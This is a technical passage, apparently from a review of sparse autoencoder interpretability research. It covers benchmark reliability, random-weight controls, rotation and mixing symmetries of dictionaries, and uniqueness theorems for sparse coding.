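Researchers can also randomize the model's weights and train the SAE as usual. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of them with random weights. For one set of copies, they drew random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and for another, they used the models' actual weights from before training. To score 100 latents from each SAE, they gave a language model a description of each latent and asked it to judge whether marks in a passage showed where the latent had fired.

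In the larger models, trained and random transformers had similar average scores. The gap was wider in small models. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which a trained model received a new random vector for each occurrence of a token, so its input carried no information about the text. Scores then fell to about chance.

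The control suggests where the interpretable latents come from. Text is already sparse, since any given word is absent from most positions. If a layer's input is a sparse sum of word directions, x = Dz, and the layer multiplies it by a random matrix W, the output is

Wx = (WD)z.

The directions have changed, but the code z is the same. An SAE can recover z and produce a latent for the word "bridge" that fires exactly where its label predicts, even though the network has learned nothing. Real transformers also have nonlinear steps, but in small experiments random nonlinear layers preserved or increased this kind of sparse structure.

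Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how widely each latent's strongest activations were spread across different tokens. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models it stayed low, with most latents tied to one token or a few. The researchers therefore claim only that average interpretability scores don't show that SAEs find more in trained models. The objection also mostly doesn't apply to steering results, because a random transformer writes no coherent text to steer.

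### How reliable the benchmarks are

A null test requires a measure that gives consistent results when repeated. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who also worked on SAEBench, tested six of its measures. He first ran each measure five times on the same published Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the evaluation's random seed. He used the spread in scores to calculate how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be trustworthy.

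The threshold for single-latent probing was 0.035. By that standard, the trained SAE and the frozen decoder in the table above, whose scores differ by 0.03, could not have been distinguished with one run of each. The threshold for five-latent probing was 0.012, well below the gap of 0.05 between their scores. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) was the noisiest measure. It removes the latents most important for recognising one class and checks whether recognition of related classes suffers less. With 50 latents removed, the threshold was 0.083 and the average score only 0.094.

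Chanin tested whether the measures track quality by training 35 SAEs on artificial activations with known features and comparing their benchmark scores with how well their directions matched the true ones. For features common enough for the SAEs to learn, the rank correlation between probing scores and this match was between 0.48 and 0.87, where 1 would mean that probing ranked the SAEs perfectly. Probing scores also tended to reach their maximum early. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although some matched the true directions much better than others.

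TPP scores had about zero correlation with SAE quality at the usual setting. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on biased data, such as examples in which all the doctors are men, then removes the latents for the irrelevant attribute and measures how much of the bias disappears. At its usual setting, SCR's correlation with quality was 0.65, but a dictionary with perfect directions and perfect codes scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents removed, the correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score lower. At that setting, both measures also fell during training on a real model. Chanin recommends abandoning them.

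This weakens part of the case for some newer designs, such as Matryoshka SAEs. *SAEBench* reported that they reconstruct activations less well than the best alternatives but do much better on SCR, among other measures. Its broader finding, that reconstruction doesn't reliably predict performance on other measures, doesn't depend on SCR alone.

Even the better measures work poorly for the comparisons that researchers usually make. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each. Only seven of 34 measures showed differences between the variants that could be distinguished from chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The most reliable of the other three was a version of probing on the 113 datasets that Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues had assembled to compare SAEs with ordinary probes. The artificial test could not cover interpretability scores, which need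 real text, or RAVEL, which needs a real language model.

### Controlling for lucky discoveries

When there are many candidates, some will look good by luck. A standard way to handle this in statistics is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected items that are spurious. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applies one method for doing this, called knockoffs, to SAE latents.

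The method generates an artificial copy of each latent's activations. The copies have the same correlations with the other latents as the originals do, but carry no extra information about the label that the researcher wants to predict. A classifier then receives both, and each latent gets the score

W = |weight of the original| − |weight of the copy|.

If a latent has nothing of its own to contribute, the original and the copy are equally likely to win. The number of latents that lose by some margin t therefore estimates how many win by that margin through luck. To hold the false discovery rate at 10%, one chooses the smallest t for which

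(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1.

Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of 32,768 latents from the small model Pythia-70M and tested which ones helped tell positive film reviews from negative ones. At t = 0.158, the method selected 129 of the 512.

The guarantee holds if the copies follow the true joint distribution of the latents. Enkhbayar generated them as if that distribution were Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions. Latent activations don't fit a Gaussian because they are never negative and are often exactly zero, so the 10% false discovery rate is approximate, and we don't know how close it is. The paper also treats the other 383 latents as noise, but the result doesn't show that they are. Controlling the false discovery rate limits wrong selections but not missed ones, and a latent that is irrelevant to film reviews may be excellent for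 something else.

The method tests whether a latent carries information about a label, not whether the model uses that information. SAEs on transformers with random weights have latents for single words, so a latent for "terrible" could pass this test even in an untrained network.

### Directions that match but never fire

The tests with artificial data judged SAEs by their decoder directions, but the encoder decides when a latent fires, so a latent can have the right direction and still not fire when its feature is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found this in a toy network like those Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition. The network compressed 32 features into eight dimensions and kept 22 of them. For each of the 22, a good TopK SAE had a latent whose cosine similarity to the feature's direction was above 0.90. But for two of the features,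 the matching latent never fired in 500 trials with the feature present, even though the cosine similarity was above 0.999. Ablating those latents had no effect because their activation was already zero.

This happened because the network's superposition stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions, as in the four-feature arrangement described earlier. The SAE learned one latent for each pair. Since latent activations can't be negative, the latent fired for one feature and never for its opposite. Forcing the latent to a negative value brought out the second feature, with an effect about 310 times as large as the average effect on the other features in one case and 203 times in the other. The latent's direction could therefore be used to steer the second feature, but its activation couldn't be used to monitor that feature.

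Part of this result arises because Bal ignored the sign when matching directions, as much of the field does, so a latent pointing in exactly the opposite direction counted as a perfect match. Keeping the sign would remove both cases. It would not fix the other cause Bal found, in a deliberately poor SAE, where a latent pointed in roughly the right direction but its activation was repeatedly not among the k largest. The paper's headline figure for that SAE, that 77% of matched features had no causal effect, counts the nearest latent for every feature, however poor the match. In a more controlled rerun, 3 of the 18 features with a cosine above 0.90 had a latent that never fired.

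Bal also tried the method on a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative prompts each. Only seven concepts had a latent with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those latents never fired. Seven cases are too few to estimate how often this happens. But checking whether a latent fires when its supposed feature is present takes almost no work, and a direction match can't replace that check.

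### Reconstruction and steering in an astronomy model

Outside language, researchers sometimes know exactly what a direction should do, so they can test more cleanly whether good scores predict causal effects. Kendiukhov (2026), in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, studied AION-1, a transformer trained on telescope images, spectra and catalogue data. One of the model's inputs is a map marking which pixels belong to a detected object. When Kendiukhov shifted this map by 25 pixels and left the image unchanged, the model's estimate of a galaxy's brightness typically fell by 79%.

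He then tried to undo the damage by adding a direction to the model's internal activations. He trained 15 SAEs of different sizes, sparsities and random seeds. For each SAE, he built a steering direction from the latents that responded most to a correctly placed map. At a fixed steering strength, these directions restored between 26% and 75% of the lost brightness, with a median of 52%. Steering with the difference between average activations for correct and shifted maps restored 64%, and beat 13 of the 15 SAEs. Principal components restored 68% to 73%.

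Reconstruction quality did not help identify the SAEs that were best for steering. The SAE with the best reconstruction left 2.3% of the variance unexplained and restored 54% of the brightness. The best SAE for steering left 6.7% unexplained, and only about a tenth of its latents were ever active. Three SAEs that differed only in their random seed restored between 46% and 64% of the brightness, so a study that trained only one could have reported either that SAEs nearly match the simple method or that they fall far behind it.

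All 15 SAEs beat a random direction of the same length, which restored 13%. They had therefore captured something the model uses, at least for this one mechanism. A frozen dictionary with its latents selected in the same way would have been a stronger baseline.

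## Which feature directions could be changed without changing anything measurable?

The three astronomy SAEs, which differed only in their random seed, clearly varied in how well they steered the model. But some changes to a dictionary's directions have no measurable effect, so we need to know which differences matter before asking whether two dictionaries disagree about a model.

Physicists call this kind of redundancy gauge freedom. For example, adding 100 volts to the electric potential at every point of a circuit leaves every current the same, because currents depend only on differences in potential. The absolute value is a convention, which engineers set by calling one point "ground". Neural networks have the same kind of redundancy, as van Nierop argued in *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024), because a continuous family of weight settings gives the same output for every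 input. *Unification of Symmetries Inside Neural Networks* (2024) compares the model's function to a physical observable and the redundancy in its weights to a gauge.

For a sparse dictionary, there are three changes to consider. Relabelling the latents is harmless. Rotating the space in which the whole model works matters when comparing models. Mixing directions that share a subspace can lead to different accounts of a single model.

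### Relabelling the latents

The order of an SAE's latents carries no information. Swapping two latents, together with their encoder weights and decoder directions, gives the same reconstructions.

Latents can be rescaled almost as freely. Making a ReLU latent's activation larger and its decoder direction proportionally shorter leaves its contribution to the reconstruction exactly the same, and the direction still points the same way. Rescaling does change the L1 penalty, so researchers usually fix the length of the decoder directions. *Aligned Training* (2026) instead multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction, so that rescaling no longer lowers the loss. In a TopK SAE, rescaling a single latent can also affect which activations are among the k largest.

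### Rotating the whole model

Before an attention or MLP part reads the residual stream, the transformer normalises the activation vector. Many recent models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, use RMSNorm, which rescales the vector to a standard length and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a gain. Leave the gains aside for now, and suppose someone wants to replace every activation vector x in the residual stream by Rx, where R is a rotation (mirror reflections work too). Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues proved in *SliceGPT* (2024) that the weights can absorb this change completely:

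1. Replace each token's initial vector e by Re, so that the stream starts out rotated.
2. A rotation preserves length, so normalising Rx gives R times the normalised x.
3. Replace every matrix W_in that reads from the stream by W_in Rᵀ, where Rᵀ is the reverse rotation. Since RᵀR cancels out, attention patterns and MLP neurons keep exactly their old values.
4. Replace every matrix W_out that writes to the stream by R W_out, and rotate its bias. Where the layer used to add Δ to x, it now adds RΔ to Rx, which gives R(x + Δ).
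5. After the last layer, replace the matrix W_head that turns the stream into next-token scores by W_head Rᵀ. The scores are the same as before.

Engineers already use this freedom to compress models. *SliceGPT* rotates the residual stream onto its principal components and deletes the least important dimensions, which removed up to 25% of Llama-2 70B's parameters while keeping 99% of its performance on standard tasks. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates models to remove extreme activation values before storing numbers at four-bit precision.

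The argument doesn't extend to the neurons inside an MLP, because rotating the input to the MLP's nonlinear function doesn't simply rotate its output (Bento and Seabra, 2026, *Gauge Quant*). A dictionary trained on MLP neurons therefore has a much more definite set of axes than one trained on the residual stream.

An SAE on the residual stream can rotate along with the model. The new encoder is W_enc Rᵀ, the new decoder is R W_dec, and the decoder bias becomes R b_dec. The encoder then computes

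σ(W_enc Rᵀ R x + b_enc) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) = z,

so the code is the same. The reconstruction is Rx̂, and its distance from Rx equals the old distance between x̂ and x. Take the dictionary of three directions at 120 degrees from the earlier worked example and turn everything by 90 degrees. The vector (−1, 1.73) becomes (−1.73, −1), d₂ becomes (−0.87, −0.5), and the code is still (0, 2, 0). The training loss, L0, explained variance, labels and steering effects all stay the same.

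### Any rotation, or only some?

Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, allows only swapping coordinates and flipping their signs. Ashkboos and colleagues allow far more changes, and the difference is due to the RMSNorm gains.

Suppose a two-dimensional stream has gains of 2 and 1. As a matrix, this operation has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1). If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the rows become (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5). Each output now depends on both coordinates, so one gain per coordinate can't express the operation. If we rotate by 90 degrees instead, the rows become (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the two gains only swap places.

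Ashkboos and colleagues first multiply the gains into the weight matrices that follow them, which leaves a plain normalisation that works with any rotation. Sweeney keeps the gains where they are, because some tools store one number per coordinate and keep working only if coordinates are just swapped or flipped in sign. For example, the common optimiser AdamW keeps a record of past gradient sizes during training. In five public models, no two coordinates had the same gains at every normalisation, so with the gains in place, no rotations other than swaps and sign flips were possible.

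Both results are correct, and they differ only in how the rotated model has to be stored. Any rotation keeps the model's outputs and the codes the same, which is the relevant condition for a dictionary.

Some older models, including the Pythia family, use LayerNorm instead, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this subtraction treats the direction in which all coordinates are equal differently from all others. Moving the subtraction into the preceding weight matrices removes this exception.

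Even the restricted version shows that a coordinate's number means little. Sweeney applied random coordinate swaps and sign flips to TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. The ten most important coordinates of a steering vector then had almost no overlap with the original ten, yet the correctly converted vector steered the model as before. The conversion must account for the signs as well as the order. A small fine-tuning update for classifying film reviews had an accuracy of 0.945 on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 0.944 after conversion to a relabelled copy of the model. When Sweeney converted it with the right order but ignored the signs, accuracy fell to 0.523, about the same as with no update.

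### Moving a dictionary between models

Rotation doesn't make the features an SAE finds ambiguous for one frozen model. The model's weights are fixed, so its activation vectors are too, and rotating only the dictionary would ruin the reconstruction. Differences between coordinate frames become a problem when someone uses a steering vector or dictionary from one model in another.

Models with a common ancestor tend to keep its coordinate frame. Sweeney compared activations to match the coordinates of Qwen2.5-1.5B with those of its descendant for mathematics, and 96% matched the coordinate with the same index. An SAE from the base model had a lower normalised error on the descendant when used unchanged (0.67) than after the best-fitting rotation (1.12). An error of 0.67 is still large for an SAE, so a dictionary may transfer poorly even between models that share a frame.

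In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), McCann claims that independently trained transformers with the same architecture compute the same function in coordinate frames that differ by a random rotation. The main evidence comes from nine public versions of Pythia-70m, trained from different random seeds. McCann trained an SAE on one version and applied it to the others at seven points in the residual stream. From the third layer onwards, explained variance was negative, meaning the SAE's reconstructions were worse than always guessing the average activation vector.

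McCann then collected the activation vectors of two models on the same tokens, as the rows of matrices A₁ and A₂, and used orthogonal Procrustes to find the rotation R that minimises ‖A₂R − A₁‖. After the rotation, the same SAE explained between 0.85 and 0.99 of the variance in the other models. The fitted rotations also looked random. Their average distance from the identity matrix was 31.99, compared with an expected 32.00 for a random rotation in 512 dimensions.

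This is one researcher's result on a small model, and it is better evidence about frames than about features. Two models with no features in common would probably also produce a random-looking R. The high explained variance doesn't settle the question either. In McCann's control on a much smaller transformer, trained to track nested brackets, the SAE explained 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. Much of the recovery could therefore come from lining up the directions of highest variance. A stricter test is whether a latent fires on the same tokens in both models. On Pythia, the average correlation rose from close to zero before the rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, which is still well short of a match.

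Sweeney's comparison of Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which were trained separately, also suggests that their activations differ by more than a rotation. The best rotation of one model's activations explained about 15% of the variance in the other's on new text, and a less restricted linear map explained 47%. These models differ in more than their random seed, so this doesn't refute McCann's result for Pythia.

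### A puzzle about the decoder directions

McCann also trained a separate SAE on each Pythia version and compared their decoder directions without rotating anything. At intermediate layers, at least 99% of the directions had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.5, and the best matches had an average cosine between 0.91 and 0.93. McCann concludes that the decoders match and only the encoders read from a rotated frame.

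This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the result. If the decoder directions represented features of the model, rotating the frame would rotate them too. In 512 dimensions, a direction and its randomly rotated counterpart are nearly perpendicular. The best match among the other dictionary's 4,096 directions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.16 by chance.

The most likely explanation is that the SAEs started from the same random directions and did not move far from them. McCann does not say whether they shared an initialisation, but used only 65,536 tokens per model to train and evaluate them, or 16 per latent, which is very little for training an SAE. If every direction ends up at a cosine of c with its starting point, and the two SAEs learn unrelated changes, matching directions will have a cosine of about c² with each other. A cosine of 0.92 then requires a c of about 0.96,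 so each direction would have turned by only about 16 degrees. Korznikov and colleagues showed with soft-frozen decoders that an SAE can stay that close to its random start and still reconstruct fairly well.

Retraining the SAEs from different random starts would show whether the decoder agreement comes from initialisation. If the average match fell to about 0.16, it would, and the agreement would not be evidence of shared features.

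*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) independently supports the narrower claim that separately trained models use unrelated frames. Oskin trained models the size of GPT-2 Small from different seeds and aligned two of them by the directions they use to output words. Their internal directions for concepts were still about 90 degrees apart, as unrelated directions would be. Oskin also trained models to adopt a random frame chosen in advance, with no loss of quality. This makes sense because rotation doesn't change the next-token loss or, as Bento and Seabra note, weight decay, which is a common training penalty on the sum of the squared weights.

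### Mixing directions that share a subspace

A dictionary's directions can also change while the model stays exactly as it is. This is easiest to see in an autoencoder with no sparsity, nonlinearity or biases, whose decoder directions are perpendicular and of length one. With these directions as the columns of W, the reconstruction is x̂ = WWᵀx. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) considers what happens when one rotates the directions among themselves, replacing W by WQ:

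(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ.

Rotating the feature directions by an orthogonal matrix Q and replacing the code z with Qᵀz leaves every reconstruction the same. Reconstruction therefore determines only the subspace that the directions span. A classifier that uses all the latents loses nothing, but one that uses a single latent may do worse, because a 45-degree rotation can spread a signal from one latent over two.

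The same paper reports a similar pattern in Pythia-160M. The researchers retrained the model for five rounds on text it had generated and compared it with a copy retrained on real text. An SAE from before the retraining fitted the model worse with every round. Fine-tuning the SAE restored most of its reconstruction quality, but classifiers that used only one latent still did worse than on the comparison model. Classifiers that used all the latents were barely affected. Mixing would produce this result, but the experiment doesn't show that it did. In Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuning the SAE also reversed most of the loss in single-latent classification.

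Sparsity is supposed to rule out such mixtures, but whether it does depends on how the features occur. Suppose a model has two features with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and consider the activation vector x = (3, 2). A dictionary of the two feature directions gives the code (3, 2), with an L1 cost of 5. Now replace them by the vectors of length one along (2, 1) and (1, 2), which are about (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The code (2.98, 0.75) reproduces x exactly:

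2.98 × (0.89, 0.45) + 0.75 × (0.45, 0.89) ≈ (3, 2).

Both dictionaries have zero error and two active latents, so their explained variance and L0 are the same. The mixed pair has the lower L1 penalty, at 3.73.

The L1 penalty is about 25% lower with the mixed pair for every vector in which neither feature is more than twice as strong as the other. If the two features always occur together in such proportions, training with an L1 penalty will favour the mixed pair over the original directions. Training a TopK SAE that allows two active latents does not favour either pair.

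The loss can favor the original directions because features sometimes occur alone. Latent activations can't be negative, so the mixed pair can't reproduce (3, 0). The closest it can get is (2.4, 1.2), with a squared error of 1.8. With λ = 0.1, the mixed pair lowers the total loss by about 0.13 on a token like (3, 2) and raises it by about 1.77 on a token like (3, 0). The original pair is better overall if tokens like (3, 0) make up more than about 7% of the total. Uniqueness theorems for sparse coding make this idea precise.

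Toy experiments have given mixed results on whether sparse autoencoders recover the true features. An interim research report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, found that a simple autoencoder with an L1 penalty recovered those of an artificial dataset. *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* later argued that the same penalty can lead latents to represent common combinations of features instead of individual features.

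In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) proved a related result for a feature that fills a whole subspace, with every direction in it equally likely. If a dictionary already has a full set of perpendicular directions for the subspace, adding a direction between them still lowers the average loss, even though the dictionary could already reconstruct every vector in the subspace. For example, suppose the original directions are the two axes, the vector is (3, 3), and the loss is half the squared error plus 0.1 per unit of activation. The penalty shrinks the best code to (2.9, 2.9), which leaves an error of (0.1, 0.1). The diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) has an inner product of 0.14 with this error, so activating it slightly reduces the error term by 0.14 per unit and raises the penalty by only 0.1 per unit. The same argument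 works for any other direction between the original ones. The proof assumes an L1 penalty and the best possible code for each input, and it doesn't cover TopK.

### Are the mixed directions wrong?

One could object that the mixed directions are the true features of such data. A commenter made a similar objection to *sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy*, an experiment in which SAEs had apparently learned combinations of the planted features. The commenter pointed out that directions off the axes gave a lower loss on that dataset, and lower loss is the usual reason for expecting an L1 penalty to find true features. One of the researchers agreed that the true features of the data were not the ones they had meant to plant.

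The objection is sound if activation vectors are the only evidence, but later layers may respond differently to the original directions than to the mixed ones. Ablating the first latent of the original dictionary turns (3, 2) into (0, 2), while ablating the first latent of the mixed dictionary removes most of both features and leaves (0.33, 0.67). If one later neuron depends only on the first coordinate and another only on the second, the original directions describe the model's computation better, and experiments on the model could show this.

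Mixing leaves the reconstruction unchanged, along with every score that depends only on it, such as explained variance and the loss increase. But it changes what each latent responds to and what happens when someone ablates it or steers with it, so it is not gauge freedom in the strict sense. Two researchers whose autoencoders have equally good reconstruction scores could give different accounts of which features a model has, and at least one of them would make wrong predictions about interventions.

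### What stays the same

The table shows which quantities stay the same under each change. "Rotation" means rotating the model and its dictionary together. "Mixing" means choosing new directions that span the same subspace and give the same reconstructions.

| Quantity | Relabelling | Rotation | Mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of a decoder direction (at length one) | same | change | change |
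| Code | same, up to order and scale | same | changes |
| Explained variance and loss increase | same | same | same |
| Inner products of a decoder direction (at length one) with model weights | same | same | change |
| Effect of ablating one latent | same | same | changes |
| Effect of removing the whole subspace | same | same | same |

Rotation preserves inner products because both vectors rotate together. If a later neuron reads the stream with the weights w, then (Rw)·(Rd) = w·d. The same holds for the weights that score the next token, so rotation doesn't change the list of words that a latent promotes. In the simplest form of attention, without position encoding, the query and key matrices that determine where a token attends affect the loss only through their product, as *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) notes. The two matrices can therefore change without affecting the model, as long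 as their product stays the same. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) proposes rewriting the whole computation in terms of such invariant quantities.

If feature directions can be mixed, fewer claims about the model are safe. Most of those concern subspaces, though how closely separate SAE runs agree on subspaces has to be measured. In Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi removed a subspace that their method had associated with month names. On prompts that called for a month, the probability that the model named one next fell from 86% to 41%, while removing a random subspace left it at 86%. Removing a subspace has the same effect whichever directions are used to describe it, so the experiment is good evidence that the model uses this subspace to name months, but it can't show that any single direction in it stands for March.

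## When does sparsity force a single answer?

In the earlier example with two features, the original directions gave sparser codes than the mixed ones once enough tokens had only one of the features. Uniqueness theorems for sparse dictionary learning give general conditions under which sparsity forces a single answer. Some cover whether each activation vector has only one sparse code when the dictionary is known, and others cover whether a different dictionary could also give sparse codes for all the activation vectors when only the vectors are known. Both questions matter for an SAE because training has to produce a dictionary and an encoder together.

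### When the dictionary is known

Suppose a code may have at most k active latents, and two such codes, z and z′, give the same activation vector. If D is the matrix of decoder directions, then Dz = Dz′, so D(z − z′) = 0. The difference z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries. A second code can therefore exist only if some set of 2k or fewer directions is linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set, so codes are unique whenever

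2k < spark(D).

In the first worked example, the three directions 120 degrees apart have a spark of 3, since any two are independent but all three add up to zero. Codes with one active latent are therefore unique, but codes with two are not. For example, (1.5, 0.87) equals 2d₁ + d₂, d₁ − d₃ and −d₂ − 2d₃. Most SAEs can't produce negative activations, so they could only use the first of these codes. The classical theorems allow negative values, so they can fail to guarantee uniqueness even when an SAE's code is unique.

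In n dimensions, any n + 1 directions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most n + 1. Directions drawn at random reach this maximum with probability one. For 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the spark is 769, far above the 80 it must exceed for codes with k = 40 to be unique. But trained directions aren't random, and a single pair pointing in exactly opposite directions lowers the spark to 2. Computing the spark of a large dictionary is also NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that practitioners therefore often rely on substitute conditions.

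### How far coherence gets

The simplest substitute is mutual coherence, written μ, which is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary. It takes one matrix multiplication to compute, and it gives a lower limit on the spark. Suppose s directions of length one have a weighted sum of zero, and take the direction with the largest weight. The other s − 1 directions must cancel it, but each contributes at most μ times that weight along it. So (s − 1)μ has to be at least 1, and

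spark(D) ≥ 1 + 1/μ.

Codes with k active latents are therefore unique if μ < 1/(2k − 1). For k = 40, the condition is μ < 1/79, or about 0.0127.

No dictionary of 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions can meet that requirement. The Welch bound gives the smallest coherence that m directions can have in n dimensions:

μ ≥ √((m − n) / (n(m − 1))) = √(3,328 / (768 × 4,095)) ≈ 0.0325.

Even a dictionary that reached this bound would guarantee uniqueness only up to k = 15. With random directions, the largest cosine would be about 0.19, which guarantees uniqueness only up to three active latents.

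The coherence guarantee is weak because it assumes that all 2k directions overlap as much as the closest pair does. The random dictionary has a spark of 769, so its codes are unique at k = 40, even though the coherence guarantee doesn't cover that case.

### Unique but unstable codes

Exact uniqueness is of little use by itself, because SAE reconstructions always have some error. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.9998, 0.0175) are one degree apart. They are linearly independent, so every code with one active latent is unique. But the two vectors differ by less than 2% of their length, and their codes have no active latent in common. A small reconstruction error can therefore switch one latent off and the other on.

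The restricted isometry property (RIP) rules this out. It requires some δ below 1 such that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most 2k non-zero entries. Any set of 2k directions then behaves roughly like a set of perpendicular ones. If two codes each reconstruct x with an error of at most ε, their reconstructions are at most 2ε apart, so the codes themselves are at most 2ε/√(1 − δ) apart. With δ = 0.5, that is less than three times the error. For the two directions one degree apart, δ is 0.99985 and the factor is about 160.

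Random dictionaries have this property with high probability if they have enough dimensions for the number of active latents. Checking a particular trained dictionary directly would mean examining every set of 80 directions out of 4,096, about 10¹⁷⁰ sets in all.

### When the dictionary is unknown

Researchers had empirical reasons to expect a unique dictionary. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) points out that different algorithms, trained on different collections of natural images, keep finding the same kind of localised wave patterns.

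Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the spark condition is enough here too, given suitable data. Suppose the activation vectors are exact sums of at most k directions from a dictionary whose spark exceeds 2k. Then any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs every vector exactly with at most k active latents must match the original, apart from the order and scale of its directions. This holds for any training method.

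When k = 1, each activation vector is a multiple of one direction, so the data lie on lines through the origin, and another dictionary of the same size needs one direction for each line. For larger k, the data lie on k-dimensional subspaces, one for each set of k directions. With enough vectors from each subspace, the other dictionary must also have k directions that span that subspace. Each direction is the intersection of the subspaces that contain it, so if the subspaces match, the directions must match too.

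This argument needs data from every possible set of k directions. In Hillar and Sommer's version with random samples, k + 1 vectors from each set are enough. For 4,096 directions and k = 40, this comes to about 10⁹⁸ vectors. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the theorem gives a sufficient number, not a necessary one. But no training set contains more than a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

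*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* extended the result to noisy data and proved that dictionaries are typically unique and stable. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, rederived the spark condition for SAEs with unlimited data. Their version assumes that every combination of s concepts can occur at every combination of strengths.

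Squires and Ravikumar also suggest computing the spark of the decoder after training, since standard SAE training places no limit on it. If the spark exceeds twice the number of active latents, the dictionary is unique among those that meet the same condition. Computing the spark is NP-hard, so they mention lower bounds based on coherence as a practical alternative. At the sizes above, however, these bounds can never exceed 32, and the test needs a spark of at least 81, so a test based on them would fail for every dictionary of that size.

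### A definition for trained SAEs

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, define uniqueness without reference to any true features. Suppose two SAEs with encoders f and f′ and dictionaries D and D′ are the results of independent training runs on unlimited data from the same source. The SAE design is nearly identifiable if, for some way Π of reordering the latents and flipping their signs,

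‖f(x) − Πf′(x)‖ ≤ ε_z for almost every x, and ‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D.

The practical implications depend on how small the two tolerances are. Researchers can measure both on real models, unlike the distance to the true features. Agreement between runs is necessary for recovering true features, if there are any, but it isn't sufficient, because two runs can agree on wrong directions.

The definition covers codes as well as dictionaries because a stable dictionary doesn't ensure stable codes. Nelson and colleagues proved this by building a dictionary that contains both a pair of perpendicular directions and a mixed pair in the same plane. The two pairs in the earlier example, which each reproduced (3, 2) exactly with two active latents, are one instance. For any continuous encoder on such a dictionary, another encoder reconstructs just as well but activates different latents on some inputs.

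The theorem shows only that such dictionaries exist. Its proof puts all the directions in a k-dimensional subspace, which no useful SAE would do. The second encoder also sometimes needs negative activations, for example to reproduce (3, 0) from the mixed pair. Allowing only positive activations would rule out that code, but many vectors would still have more than one code. For example, (3, 0.5) equals 3 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1), but it is also about 2 × (1, 0) + 1.12 × (0.89, 0.45), which uses one direction from the mixed pair.

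### When two runs must nearly agree

Nelson and colleagues also proved a positive result using a weaker form of the isometry property, which they call the approximate restricted isometry property. It covers only the sets of directions that the data produce, rather than every set of 2k directions. For any two activation vectors, the isometry inequality must hold for codes on the set of all latents active on either vector.

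Their theorem makes the following further assumptions about both SAEs:

- For every latent, there are two activation vectors whose sets of active latents have only that latent in common. Any two latents also occur in sets that don't overlap.
- Within each set of k active latents, the activations vary in all k dimensions. For example, two of them can't always keep the same ratio.
- The activation vectors have limited length, and the reconstruction error stays below a fixed limit on all of them.
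- The activations are the best possible fit, given which latents are active.

Under these conditions, the two dictionaries are the same except for order and sign, and so are the codes, with any remaining differences at most proportional to the reconstruction error. The proof is similar to Hillar and Sommer's. Each set of active latents in one SAE must span nearly the same subspace as some set in the other. If two sets in one SAE share exactly one latent, the corresponding sets in the other also share exactly one, so the directions of these two shared latents can be matched.

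The limit on the error is extremely strict. The formal theorem requires every error to be shorter than

ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√k(α + 2)),

where α depends only on δ and is at most 1, and ζ measures how much the codes vary within a set of active latents. Since ζ can't exceed the length of a code, the most favourable values for k = 40 give a limit of about 0.7% of the length of the longest activation vector. Nelson and colleagues scaled their inputs to length one, and their most accurate SAE on a language model had a mean squared error of 0.148. A typical error was therefore about 38% of the vector's length, more than 50 times the limit. The value of ζ that the proof actually guarantees is smaller by thousands of orders of magnitude at these sizes. The theorem identifies properties that favour agreement, but it doesn't guarantee agreement for any SAE in the paper.

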